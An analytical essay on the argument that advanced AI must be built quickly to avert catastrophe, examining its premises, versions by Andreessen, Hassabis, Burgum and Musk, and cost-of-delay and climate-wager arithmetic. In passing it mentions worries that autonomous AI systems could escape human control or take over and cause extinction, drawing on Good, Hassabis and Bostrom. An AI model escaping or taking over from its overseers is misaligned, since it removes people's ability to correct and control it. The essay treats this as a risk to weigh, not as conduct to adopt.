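# The argument that AI must be built to avert catastrophe, and its critics

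## What the argument claims and how its parts differ

The necessity argument for artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that people must build advanced AI because it is the only way to avert some catastrophe. Depending on the speaker, the catastrophe may be climate change, disease, national bankruptcy, or defeat by a rival power. Executives, investors and officials use the argument to defend AI's heavy electricity use, the rapid construction of data centers, and light regulation. The argument differs from the inevitability claim, which is that AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. Neither implies the other, since a useless technology could be inevitable and a badly needed one might never be built.

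Most of the argument's prominent proponents run or finance AI companies. Demis Hassabis heads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies depend on. Marc Andreessen invests in technology firms, and Elon Musk's companies build rockets, cars, robots and AI models. All four stand to gain if listeners accept the argument, which is a good reason to check its premises but not to assume they are false. Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, has also made a version of the argument.

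Their critics come from several fields and do not form a single group. *The AI climate hoax*, by the climate analyst Joshi (2026), examines the logic and evidence of the climate version. Six environmental and digital-rights organisations supported the work, including Friends of the Earth U.S. Campaigners have interests too, so their work needs the same checking. Scholars of technology have studied the language. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) critiques a dozen common stories about AI, including the story that it transforms sustainability, and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analyses 14 texts by AI executives. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced systems might escape human control or help people do mass harm, worry instead that building in a hurry could itself cause a catastrophe.

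### Data centres and two kinds of AI

AI runs mostly in data centres, which hold racks of servers (the computers that do the calculating), storage, networking equipment, cooling, and batteries and generators for power cuts. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics, reports in *Energy demand from AI* that servers use about 60% of data centres' electricity on average. Cooling's share ranges from about 7% in efficient, very large centres to over 30% in less efficient ones that companies run for themselves.

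*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, 2026) reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) and projects that they will use about 950 by 2030, or around 3% of world electricity demand. Consumption in centres that specialise in AI rose by 50% in 2025, against 17% for data centres as a whole. Three per cent is a modest share, but data centres are clustered, so a global average is a poor guide to the strain on any particular grid. In 2024 they used around 540 kilowatt-hours per person in the United States and less than one per person in Africa.

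This report distinguishes narrow machine learning from generative AI. Narrow machine learning means systems that developers train for one task, such as forecasting wind power or reading satellite images. Rehak's example is a program that learns from past load data when to switch a data centre's cooling units on and off; it could not put together a music playlist. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, code or other content, including general-purpose chatbots and agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Rehak also classifies large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as narrow AI. That classification is now outdated, since a single model can write prose, program computers and work through long tasks.

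The energy use of these systems varies greatly, even within generative AI. The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. Generating video, reasoning at length or running an agent can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

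Public debate tends to use "AI" for many different things. Rehak calls this usage "Zeitgeist AI", in which the term can mean statistics, apps, robots or the internet in general. This weakens the necessity argument, because a speaker can cite the achievements of one kind of system while asking for the electricity to run another. Joshi argues that the climate case for AI does this.

### The premises

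Speakers rarely lay the argument out in full. They give a piece of it in an interview or a speech and leave the audience to supply the rest. Put in order, the pieces are these:

1. A catastrophe threatens.
2. People will not avert it without AI.
3. AI would avert it.
4. AI must come soon and at large scale.
5. The costs of building it are smaller than the catastrophe.
6. Constraints, such as safety rules, planning permits and limits on energy use, would slow it.

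The conclusion is that society should build AI fast and lift the constraints.

Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence. Premise 3 is about a world with AI, and a laboratory can support it with its own results, such as a protein structure or a better battery material. Premise 2 is about a world in which nobody builds AI. To support it, someone has to show that solar panels, carbon taxes, vaccines, treaties and everything else would fall short even when combined. Good results from AI systems, however many there are, are not evidence that these alternatives would fall short.

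The fourth premise contains two claims, that AI is needed soon and that it is needed at large scale. Each needs its own support. AI might be indispensable but not needed for another thirty years, or the only AI needed might be a few modest systems that require no new power stations.

The AI safety objection targets premise 5. The costs of building AI include any harm the technology may do, as well as electricity, money and emissions. In Perrigo's interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), Hassabis describes two such harms. People could use the systems destructively, for instance to search for toxins instead of cures, and increasingly autonomous systems could escape human control. If either risk is large enough, premise 5 fails even if the first four hold, because building AI would replace one catastrophe with another.

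Huang gave an example of premise 6 when he told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026) that overreaction to fears about AI could slow its adoption and weaken America's competitive edge. Some constraints surely do cause delay, but the conclusion also requires that the delay do more harm than the constraint prevents. The answer will differ between a wind-farm permit, a limit on exhaust from gas turbines and a safety test for a new model.

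Someone can also accept most of the premises and reject the conclusion, as Hassabis does. He expects AI to be the most beneficial technology ever invented if people build it "properly and responsibly", and he asks for international standards for building and deploying it. On his account, premise 3 depends partly on some of the constraints.

### Three versions

Speakers fill in the word "catastrophe" in three main ways, and the choice changes which premises carry the weight.

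The first version concerns lives. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and described the deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented as a form of murder. Defenders of this version can quantify it by calculating a cost of delay, the harm that earlier arrival of the technology would have prevented. This version hardly needs premise 2. If AI cures some people whom nothing else would have cured in time, then people die because of delay, even if ordinary medicine goes on curing most of the others. It does need a fairly definite form of premise 3, specifying which deaths and by when, and it needs premise 5, because AI that arrives early and unsafe may also cause deaths.

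Hassabis gave the climate version in the same interview with Perrigo. He first said that AI solutions will help with the biggest problems, including climate and disease. A few sentences later he said he did not expect the world to solve climate change "in any other way, other than more technology", because collective action would not come together quickly enough. He then compared AI to the cavalry, which makes it a rescuer rather than a helper. The comparison suggests that only AI can stop global warming, but what he said was slightly weaker. He called technology indispensable, "including AI assisted technologies", and wind turbines and heat pumps are technology as well. A bolder version, the climate wager, accepts higher emissions now in the expectation that AI will cut them by more later. Huang's advice to "lean into AI", which Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes, is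 an example.

The third version is about national rivalry. "What's going to save the planet is winning the AI arms race," Burgum told reporters at a gas industry conference in Italy, as Schonhardt and Hiar reported in *Burgum* (2025). He said the country needed power for this immediately. He also said the real existential threat was losing the race for lack of electricity, while rising temperatures were a solvable problem for the next generation.

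In this version premise 2 is true almost by definition, since a country can hardly win an AI race without AI. The difficulty is all in defending premise 1, which requires explaining why losing would be a catastrophe, and of what kind. When Schonhardt and Hiar asked Burgum's department a question of this sort, a spokesperson called their questions sensational and ill-informed, and repeated that winning against China was critical.

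Burgum's critics in the same report mostly did not dispute that there was a race. Jesse Jenkins, an energy modeller at Princeton University, pointed out that the administration was blocking the fastest-growing and most cost-effective sources of new American electricity, and said it was hard to see how the country could win that way. He was objecting to the step from Burgum's premises to his policy. A government that needed power at once would take it from offshore wind as well as gas, so accepting all six premises does not by itself give anyone a reason to prefer Burgum's fuels.

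### Five claims and one town

Much of the confusion comes from five claims that sound alike: that AI is helpful for averting catastrophe, that it is the best means, that it is sufficient, that it is necessary, and that it is urgent. A hypothetical case with invented numbers shows how they differ.

A town in a long drought uses 10 million litres of water a day. In four years its reservoir will be able to supply only 4 million, leaving a gap of 6 million. A firm offers to build a desalination plant, which turns seawater into drinking water. The plant would take two years to build and would yield 5 million litres a day. The firm tells the town that nothing else can save it, but the town has other options. Mending its leaking mains would save 2.5 million litres a day, a pipeline from the next district would bring in another 2.5 million, and limits on watering lawns would save 1.5 million.

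| Claim | Meaning | Is it true of the plant? |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | It reduces the harm | Yes, by 5 million litres a day |
| Best means | It does better than any other single measure | Yes by volume; by cost, the town does not know yet |
| Sufficient | It removes the harm by itself | No, it falls 1 million litres short |
| Necessary | Nothing else, alone or in combination, removes the harm | No, the other three measures yield 6.5 million litres |
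| Urgent | Any delay worsens the outcome | Not yet, the town has two years in which to decide |

Now suppose the firm sets up a small pilot plant on the beach, and it produces excellent water for a month. The mayor says, "The plant works and we need water, so we need the plant." The first two statements are true, but the third does not follow from them. The pilot is evidence for the top row of the table, and a second month of clean water would be more evidence for the same row. Somebody would have to inspect the pipes to learn anything about the fourth row.

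The slide from "necessary" to "helpful" matters because it changes what the plant's cost should be compared with. Say the plant costs 200 million dollars, the drought would do a billion dollars of damage, and the other three measures cost 150 million together. If the plant is necessary, the town should compare 200 million with a billion, and sign. If it is merely helpful, the town should compare 200 million with 150 million, and the plant loses, especially since it leaves the town short of water. Premise 5 compares the cost of AI with the size of the catastrophe, which is correct only if premise 2 is true. Once there are alternatives, AI has to be compared with them on cost, speed and risk instead. Alternatives also make it harder for a firm to win favours, such as a waiver of the limits on dumping brine into the bay, than if it were the town's only hope.

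Even if a town needs desalination, it doesn't necessarily need this firm's plant, because it could buy one from another firm. The argument for building AI similarly moves from technology to AI, from AI to one kind of AI, and from that kind to particular companies' plans to build it.

The firm can reasonably reply that the council has promised to mend the mains for twenty years and never done it, so the plant is the only practical option even if others exist on paper. This is Hassabis's point about collective action, and it is the most serious support for premise 2 from anyone quoted here. The claim that the plant is necessary then becomes a forecast that the council will not act, which could well be right. But the forecast may help to bring itself about, because a council that expects a plant has one more excuse to leave the mains alone. The plant also needs the council to connect it, pay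 for it and supervise it. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, makes a similar complaint about AI and the climate, arguing that technical progress may not change political relations quickly enough to prevent the worst. Hassabis and Jacobin both start from doubt about politics, but he concludes that technology has to solve the problem, while the magazine doubts that it can under current politics.

### Who says "only"

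Few speakers state the strict claim that AI is the only way to avert catastrophe. Musk is the clearest exception, in his remarks on the US national debt. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he had hoped to slow the country's bankruptcy long enough for AI and robots to "help solve" the debt. Then he corrected himself and said "it's the only thing that could solve the national debt." Without AI and robots, he added, the country was certain to go bankrupt.

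A study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, provides a rough test of his claim. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimated how an AI-driven rise in productivity would affect the federal budget. A once-in-a-generation jump in productivity could cut deficits by about 5 percentage points of national output by 2036, but side effects particular to AI, such as longer lifespans, could take back more than half of that gain. AI would help considerably but probably wouldn't close the budget gap, even in the more optimistic scenarios.

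Fortune (2026) set this finding beside an earlier and slightly softer remark of Musk's, that AI and robotics were "pretty much the only thing" that would solve the debt crisis. The two conflict over whether AI would be sufficient, since Harris and colleagues give reason to doubt premise 3, that AI would solve the debt. Whether anything else could solve it is a separate question. Spending cuts and higher taxes are the obvious candidates. They are painful, and Congress may refuse them, as in the example of the council and its leaking mains. But they remain available, so "nothing else will solve" the debt is too strong as a statement about what is possible.

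Most other speakers claim much less. The positions that Jacobin collects are hedged with "could" and "might". Reid Hoffman, an investor, says AI could help the people who are building fusion power. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, thinks it could improve the science of cooling the Earth with particles in the upper atmosphere. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hopes for carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat. In *Could AI Save the Planet?*, Nordhaus (2026) defends the construction of data centres against their environmental critics and sees "remarkable opportunities" in it for the electricity grid, clean technology and the environment. The IEA describes AI as potentially an important tool for energy security and sustainability. All of these are claims that AI is helpful. Even Andreessen's broadest statement, that more technology can solve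 any material problem, leaves open whether something else could solve it too.

Pérez-Urbina's study gives some systematic support for treating speakers one at a time. He read the 14 texts, from 2017 to 2025, sentence by sentence, marked where each expressed or resisted an excessive faith in technology, and scored the balance. He found that the executives were "not a monolithic bloc". Their positions varied widely and moved further apart after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, even as enthusiasm rose overall. The scores rest on one author's reading of a small set of texts, and he presents them as rough guides. Still, the variation would be hard to reconcile with a single Silicon Valley doctrine.

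Critics can answer the claim that only AI can cut emissions by showing that the world has other ways to do it. This objection hardly affects Hoffman, who never made that claim. But Hoffman's weaker claim also justifies less. If AI could help fusion researchers, that is a reason to give it to them, but not to waive a power station's pollution limits or a model's safety tests.

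## Building AI to save lives: the cost of delay

The life-saving version of the argument is much older than the companies that now make it. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, opened a 1965 paper with the words "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

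In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat traces Good's opening sentence to the Cold War. Barrat thinks Good saw the arms race, pollution and war as too complex for unaided human thought, and had already seen computers help to win one war. Some of this is reconstruction, since Barrat learned about Good from Good's friends after his death. Good's opening sentence says that survival depends on the machines, but he was more tentative when he described what they would do. He wrote that they would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems made by "microbes and men".

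Good also wrote that the machine would be our last necessary invention only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote him often leave out. He had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

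In 1998, in a third-person biographical note for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat, who shares its pessimism, later got a copy from Good's former assistant. The note does not refute the 1965 claim, but it shows how much that claim depended on people being able to control the machines.

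### Recent promises

Marc Andreessen argued twice in 2023 for building AI quickly. In June he called developing it a "moral obligation" to our children and to the future (SiliconANGLE, 2023). In his October manifesto he went further, describing deaths caused by delaying AI as a form of murder. He wrote that AI can save lives "if we let it" and named car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death it could fix.

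Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) granted that the medical passage alone would have made a powerful argument. But Andreessen went on to list "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he considers enemies. This damages his argument, because showing that delay kills more people than haste requires estimating the risks of both, and he had just made opponents of the people who estimate the risks of haste.

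Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a milder argument. Fortune (2023) compared the two men and found that both thought safety should not stand in the way of releasing new technology. Altman's reason was that developers cannot work out in a laboratory what is safe and have to learn it from public use. This argument for speed does not depend on how many people AI would cure. If he is right, waiting a year would make AI little safer.

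In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagined a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would fit a century of scientific progress into a decade. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström discusses this alongside Amodei's 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, which covers loss of control, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs, and ends with the words "We have no time to lose." Speeding up a century of progress implies that human scientists would eventually make the same progress without AI. AI would then be necessary for the people who would die in the meantime, so the question is how many of them there are.

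### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that D people die each year and that AI, once it arrives, would prevent a share p of those deaths. Delaying it by T years then costs T·p·D lives. Suppose also that the delay lowers the probability that AI kills everyone, and call the reduction r. With N people alive, the delay saves r·N lives on average. It is worth its cost if

r > T·p·D / N

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI would prevent all of these deaths, including those from old age, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the delay would still save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points.

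| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost per year of delay | Break-even risk reduction, 1 year | Break-even risk reduction, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62 million | 0.76 points | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.38 points | 3.8 points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.076 points | 0.76 points |
| 2% | 1.2 million | 0.015 points | 0.15 points |

The last row is roughly what AI would achieve if it ended road deaths and did nothing else.

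How hard it is to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points in a year depends on how large the risk is to begin with. For someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone, the year has to remove only about 4% of the risk, while for someone who puts the chance at 1%, it has to remove 75%. If the risk is below 0.75%, a one-year delay loses more lives than it saves even if it makes AI perfectly safe, assuming AI really would prevent all deaths. People who agree about the medical benefits and the formula can therefore still disagree about whether to pause.

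Changing the assumptions can raise or lower the threshold. The formula counts every life equally, but a cure for an 85-year-old's heart failure may add only a few years. If the people AI rescues would gain 10 years each on average, while extinction would cost the average person 40, the threshold falls to a quarter of its value, about 0.19 points. If AI stopped ageing, everyone would have the same long future to lose, and the threshold would return to about 0.75. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity instead of all of it would raise the threshold tenfold.

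AI might also protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, in which case a delay would leave them exposed for longer. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and AI would remove that risk, the threshold for a one-year delay rises by 0.1 percentage points.

T is easy to get wrong because delaying an AI model by a year does not always delay a cure by a year. New treatments have to pass clinical trials, and then hospitals have to buy them and learn to use them. Where trials are the bottleneck, delaying a model causes fewer deaths than the formula suggests. The effect also depends on which models a rule slows. Fortune (2023) answered Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. A rule aimed at general-purpose agents might not affect protein-prediction software. But some proposals are broader. In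 their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask for a global ban on advanced AI and on research into better algorithms, which would surely delay some cures.

Finally, r may be zero or negative. A badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes, or to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden jump in progress when it ended. The whole calculation depends on r, which can't be estimated from a mortality table.

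### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has studied this trade-off twice and reached very different results, mainly because he counted different people. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of its future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify waiting up to ten million years. Today's 62 million deaths a year make almost no difference to this calculation, which is a reason some readers reject his way of counting.

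Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now. Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability, much like Good's machine. Bostrom thinks building it is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because a patient who refuses the surgery also dies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody does.

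His first calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

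That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The figure also comes from comparing building AI with never building it, so it doesn't apply to a proposal to wait two years. Bostrom seems to have had doubts about how firmly to state the result. In the PDF of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls it "clear" that people alive now would live longer, on average, if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the forum version he calls it only "plausible".

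He then asks how long to wait. In his basic model people go on dying at a constant rate until launch, while safety research reduces the danger by a fixed fraction each year. The best waiting time is

t = (1/s) × ln[ q(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where q is the risk if AI launched today, s is the rate at which that risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. A result of zero or less means launching immediately. With an initial risk of 20% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. With an initial risk of 50% it is over nine years. If research achieves nothing, the model recommends immediate launch even at a 95% risk of killing everyone, because waiting wouldn't help. Valuing future years slightly less than present ones, by 3% a year, turns that last recommendation into "never" and the eight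 months into 2.6 years.

Bostrom sets the death rate m₀ at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, to match the 40 years that people have left on average. Applied to 8.2 billion people, this gives 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Real death rates are low for the young and high for the old, so a constant rate that yields the right average lifespan greatly overstates early deaths. This doesn't affect the choice between launching now and never launching, but it matters a lot for a short delay. With the actual rate of about 0.76% in the same formula, the eight-month wait becomes roughly eleven years. That is somewhat too long, since the people waiting would grow older and die at a rising rate, but the answer is still years rather than months. When the initial risk is only 5%, the optimal wait is zero with either rate.

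Bostrom's more elaborate models start from the same 2.5% and assume, plausibly, that safety research speeds up once researchers have the real system to study. They could test it in confinement and use it to help with the research, so the danger might fall quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for another year or so, and slowly after that. A pause is therefore most valuable between building the system and releasing it widely, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also shows that it is better to base the launch decision on test results than to fix a date in advance. He says that no particular policy follows from the models alone. If one did, it would involve slowing down at the most important moment, which Andreessen's objection to "any deceleration" would rule out.

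An earlier model gave broadly similar results. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added the worrying corollary that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles.

### Objections to Bostrom

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences, finds the 2026 paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, measures people's welfare while ignoring most of what they want, and does not mention consent. He thinks few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

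The demand for consent is reasonable, but it applies to delay as well, because people who would die during a pause have not agreed to it either. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a rule made by the healthy and comfortable could well neglect them. A worldwide majority vote would at least include them, though the majority could still outvote them.

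A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a sound ethics and is worth working out separately. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

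The commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. A politician asked about a world in which everyone becomes infertile but lives out a happy life would call it a catastrophe. This seems right, and it is enough to show that the existing-people view leaves out something most people value. It is less certain how much they value it. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

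One critic commenting on the post also predicted that readers would forget the qualifications and remember a vague endorsement of speed. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026). His next line said that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

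### Is delay murder?

Andreessen's charge is more careful than it first appears. He was writing about AI that someone "prevented from existing", so he was accusing people who block a rescue, not everyone who fails to attempt one. A bystander who watches a stranger drown does wrong, but one who holds back the lifeguard does something much closer to killing, as would an official who knowingly kept a tested, working cure from dying patients.

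Slowing AI differs from withholding a known remedy in two ways. The cure does not exist yet, and nobody knows whether it will, so no official is keeping it from an identifiable patient. Building AI to find it also puts other people in danger. A speed limit on ambulances in a crowded street will sometimes result in a patient's death, yet nobody calls the limit murder, because pedestrians have a claim not to be run over. If the limit is too low, the people who set it should answer for the extra deaths, but the charge is bad judgement, not murder, and proving it requires comparing the risk to patients with the risk to pedestrians.

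Fortune asked about the lives AI could end. If blocking AI that would have prevented a death counts as murder, then causing a death by releasing AI too early should count at least as much.

The argument also has to account for cheaper ways of saving lives. Suppose a health charity can save a life for 5,000 dollars. A hundred billion dollars would save 20 million people, if the charity remained as effective at that scale. To do as much good, the same sum spent on AI would have to bring forward cures for the causes of a tenth of all deaths by more than three years. It might. An investor who believes that failing to save lives is a form of killing has to make this comparison before buying chips, and before spending on anything else, such as a second house.

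Andreessen could reply that he asks nobody to fund AI and only asks governments not to obstruct it. This is consistent, since a duty not to obstruct a rescue is narrower than a duty to pay for one. But it gives up much of the manifesto's emotional force, because a person with no duty to fund a cure is hardly a murderer for declining to build it. The narrower duty also does not cover companies that cite the lives at stake when asking for subsidies or public land, since they are asking for help.

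### Waiting and the national debt

Elon Musk's claim about the US national debt is also an argument about time. Patel asked him why he had bothered to cut government spending if AI and robots were about to make the economy grow at double-digit rates. Musk answered that the cuts were meant to buy time. He also said that the government had found it extremely hard to cut even obvious waste and fraud, and he uses this as evidence that Congress will not solve the debt problem by ordinary means.

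A modest version of the claim has some support. According to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025), US debt would level off at 113% of national output, without austerity, if AI made productivity grow half a percentage point a year faster than official projections. The debt would then stop growing relative to the economy, but it would not disappear. The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, is also fairly hopeful, but warns that this would work only if Washington left displaced workers without support, according to Angelo's *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (2026).

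In their Brookings study, Harris and colleagues are less hopeful, because side effects of AI would undo much of the improvement in the deficit. Pringle (2026), in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way to fix the $40 trillion…*, writes that up to two thirds of the improvement would be lost. People who lose their jobs would need income support, and military spending would probably rise. Income would shift from wages to profits, which the government taxes less, and heavy investment would push up interest rates. People would also live longer and draw Social Security, the public pension, for more years.

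Longer lives are therefore a benefit in Andreessen's argument and a cost in Musk's. That is no reason to refuse a cure, but someone who promises both cures and solvency cannot count both at full value. In *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget*, Riedl (2026) argues that Congress cannot wait for AI to fix the deficit. If people stayed healthy longer, raising the retirement age would recover some of the money, but that would require a law, which Congress could pass without AI.

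## Using more energy now in the hope that AI solves climate change later

In the argument that AI will save lives, the main harm comes from waiting. In the climate version, building AI also does harm, because data centres that run on fossil fuel add to the warming that AI is supposed to stop. Supporters of this version accept that and expect AI to cut emissions later by more than it adds now.

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, endorsed this bet in October 2024 at a Washington conference held by a think tank he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. Business Insider reported that the presenters asked him whether the world could meet AI's energy needs without disregarding its conservation goals. He replied that the world would miss its climate goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it." He agreed that AI's needs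 would be a problem, but said he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than hold AI back and have the problem regardless. TechSpot reported that he also mentioned better batteries and power lines, but expected AI's enormous energy needs to outweigh any savings from them.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that there was "no question" the world would be using "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years. But he thought people had never been better prepared to move to sustainable energy, and he advised anyone who wanted to "turn a corner on climate change" to embrace AI. He did not commit to one source of energy, saying "It could be solar, it could be nuclear" before also naming fission, fusion and hydro. Noah Gordon, who quotes the interview in Jacobin, calls Huang agnostic about whether AI would stop climate change.

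Other technology leaders have mostly not endorsed the wager. Sam Altman said in 2024 that an energy breakthrough "is essential for AI's future", according to Fortune (2025). That reverses the order of the wager, since AI would need the breakthrough before it could flourish. (Altman has invested in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion plant.) *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Bill Gates named AI as one of the key technologies for climate solutions in a memo written before the 2025 UN climate conference. Demis Hassabis has wondered whether AI might deliver the "perfect battery". In these remarks, none of the three says that the world should accept higher emissions in the meantime.

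Even Schmidt said in 2025 that "we don't know what AI will deliver," though he was sure that it was coming fast. In *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026), he proposed that data centres sit next to their own power sources so that households would not pay for them. The article does not mention climate change or specify a fuel. His 2024 remark expressed a preference between two bets but gave no odds for either.

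### Are the targets lost anyway?

Schmidt's forecast has held up so far. The climate campaigner McKibben (2026) wrote in *Switch to the Sun* that the UN climate talks in Antalya, Turkey, collapsed in November 2026 without an agreed text. Shortly before, the big powers had said in a three-way announcement from Beijing that they wanted to produce more oil. Dotson, an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists, rejects the wager but agrees that the world has lost its chance to limit warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius and that current policies fall short of the world's emissions targets.

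Further emissions still do harm after a climate target is missed, because warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, puts the rise at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A tonne emitted after the world has passed 1.5°C therefore adds about as much warming as a tonne emitted before, and it probably does more damage, since harm tends to grow faster as temperatures climb.

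Schmidt may have meant the weaker claim that restraint by AI companies would not be enough to meet the climate targets, which is very likely true. The same is true of cement makers, airlines and almost every other industry on its own, and if each industry used this as a reason not to limit its emissions, the combined emissions would be large.

Schmidt also left out the option of building AI while regulating the fuel that powers it. Disconnect restates his choice as one between missing the climate targets without AI and missing them by more with an "alien intelligence" (Schmidt's phrase) to help. Dotson reports modelling by his organisation in which gas would supply most of the new demand from American data centres under current policies, while clean sources such as wind and solar would supply most of it under better policies, even with a lot of new data centres. The organisation campaigns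 for such policies, so its modelling deserves scrutiny. If it is even roughly right, though, a country could have the AI and avoid most of the extra pollution by choosing cleaner power.

### A sum with invented numbers

Because warming depends on total emissions, a tonne emitted now and a tonne avoided later roughly cancel out in the long run. The wager can therefore be written as a sum, in which all the numbers are invented.

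Suppose that unconstrained building adds half a gigatonne (Gt, a billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide a year for 25 years, or 12.5 Gt in all. With probability p, AI finds something that cuts emissions by 2 Gt a year from the end of year 10. Over the remaining 15 years that would save 30 Gt, so the average saving is 30p. The wager pays if

30p > 12.5

which means that p must be greater than about 0.42. An optimist might well accept those odds.

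The calculation so far makes the strong assumption that none of these cuts would happen without unconstrained building. Under constraints, AI companies would still build data centres and researchers would still use AI, only more slowly or on cleaner power. Suppose that three quarters of the cuts would have come anyway. Even if the search for a remedy were certain to succeed, lifting the constraints would then cut only an extra 7.5 Gt while adding 12.5 Gt, so the wager would increase emissions overall.

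A quarter corresponds to a fairly long delay. If the constraints put off the discovery by three years and nine months, and the same cuts then follow, the world loses 3.75 × 2 = 7.5 Gt of reductions. Even if success were certain, the wager would be worthwhile only if the constraints delayed the remedy by more than six years and three months.

| Assumptions | Extra emissions | Cuts that depend on lifting constraints | Probability needed |
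|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 12.5 Gt | 30 Gt | 42% |
| Cuts start after year 15 | 12.5 Gt | 20 Gt | 63% |
| Only a quarter of the cuts depend on lifting constraints | 12.5 Gt | 7.5 Gt | No probability suffices |
| Data centres switch to clean power after year 5 | 2.5 Gt | 30 Gt | 8% |
| Clean power after year 5, and only a quarter of the cuts | 2.5 Gt | 7.5 Gt | 33% |

The last two rows show the best case for Huang's version, in which heavy fossil fuel use is temporary. The wager looks much better in these scenarios, but they require closing or idling gas plants that are only a few years old, and owners usually expect to run a gas plant for decades. A promise to switch would be more credible if it came with a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

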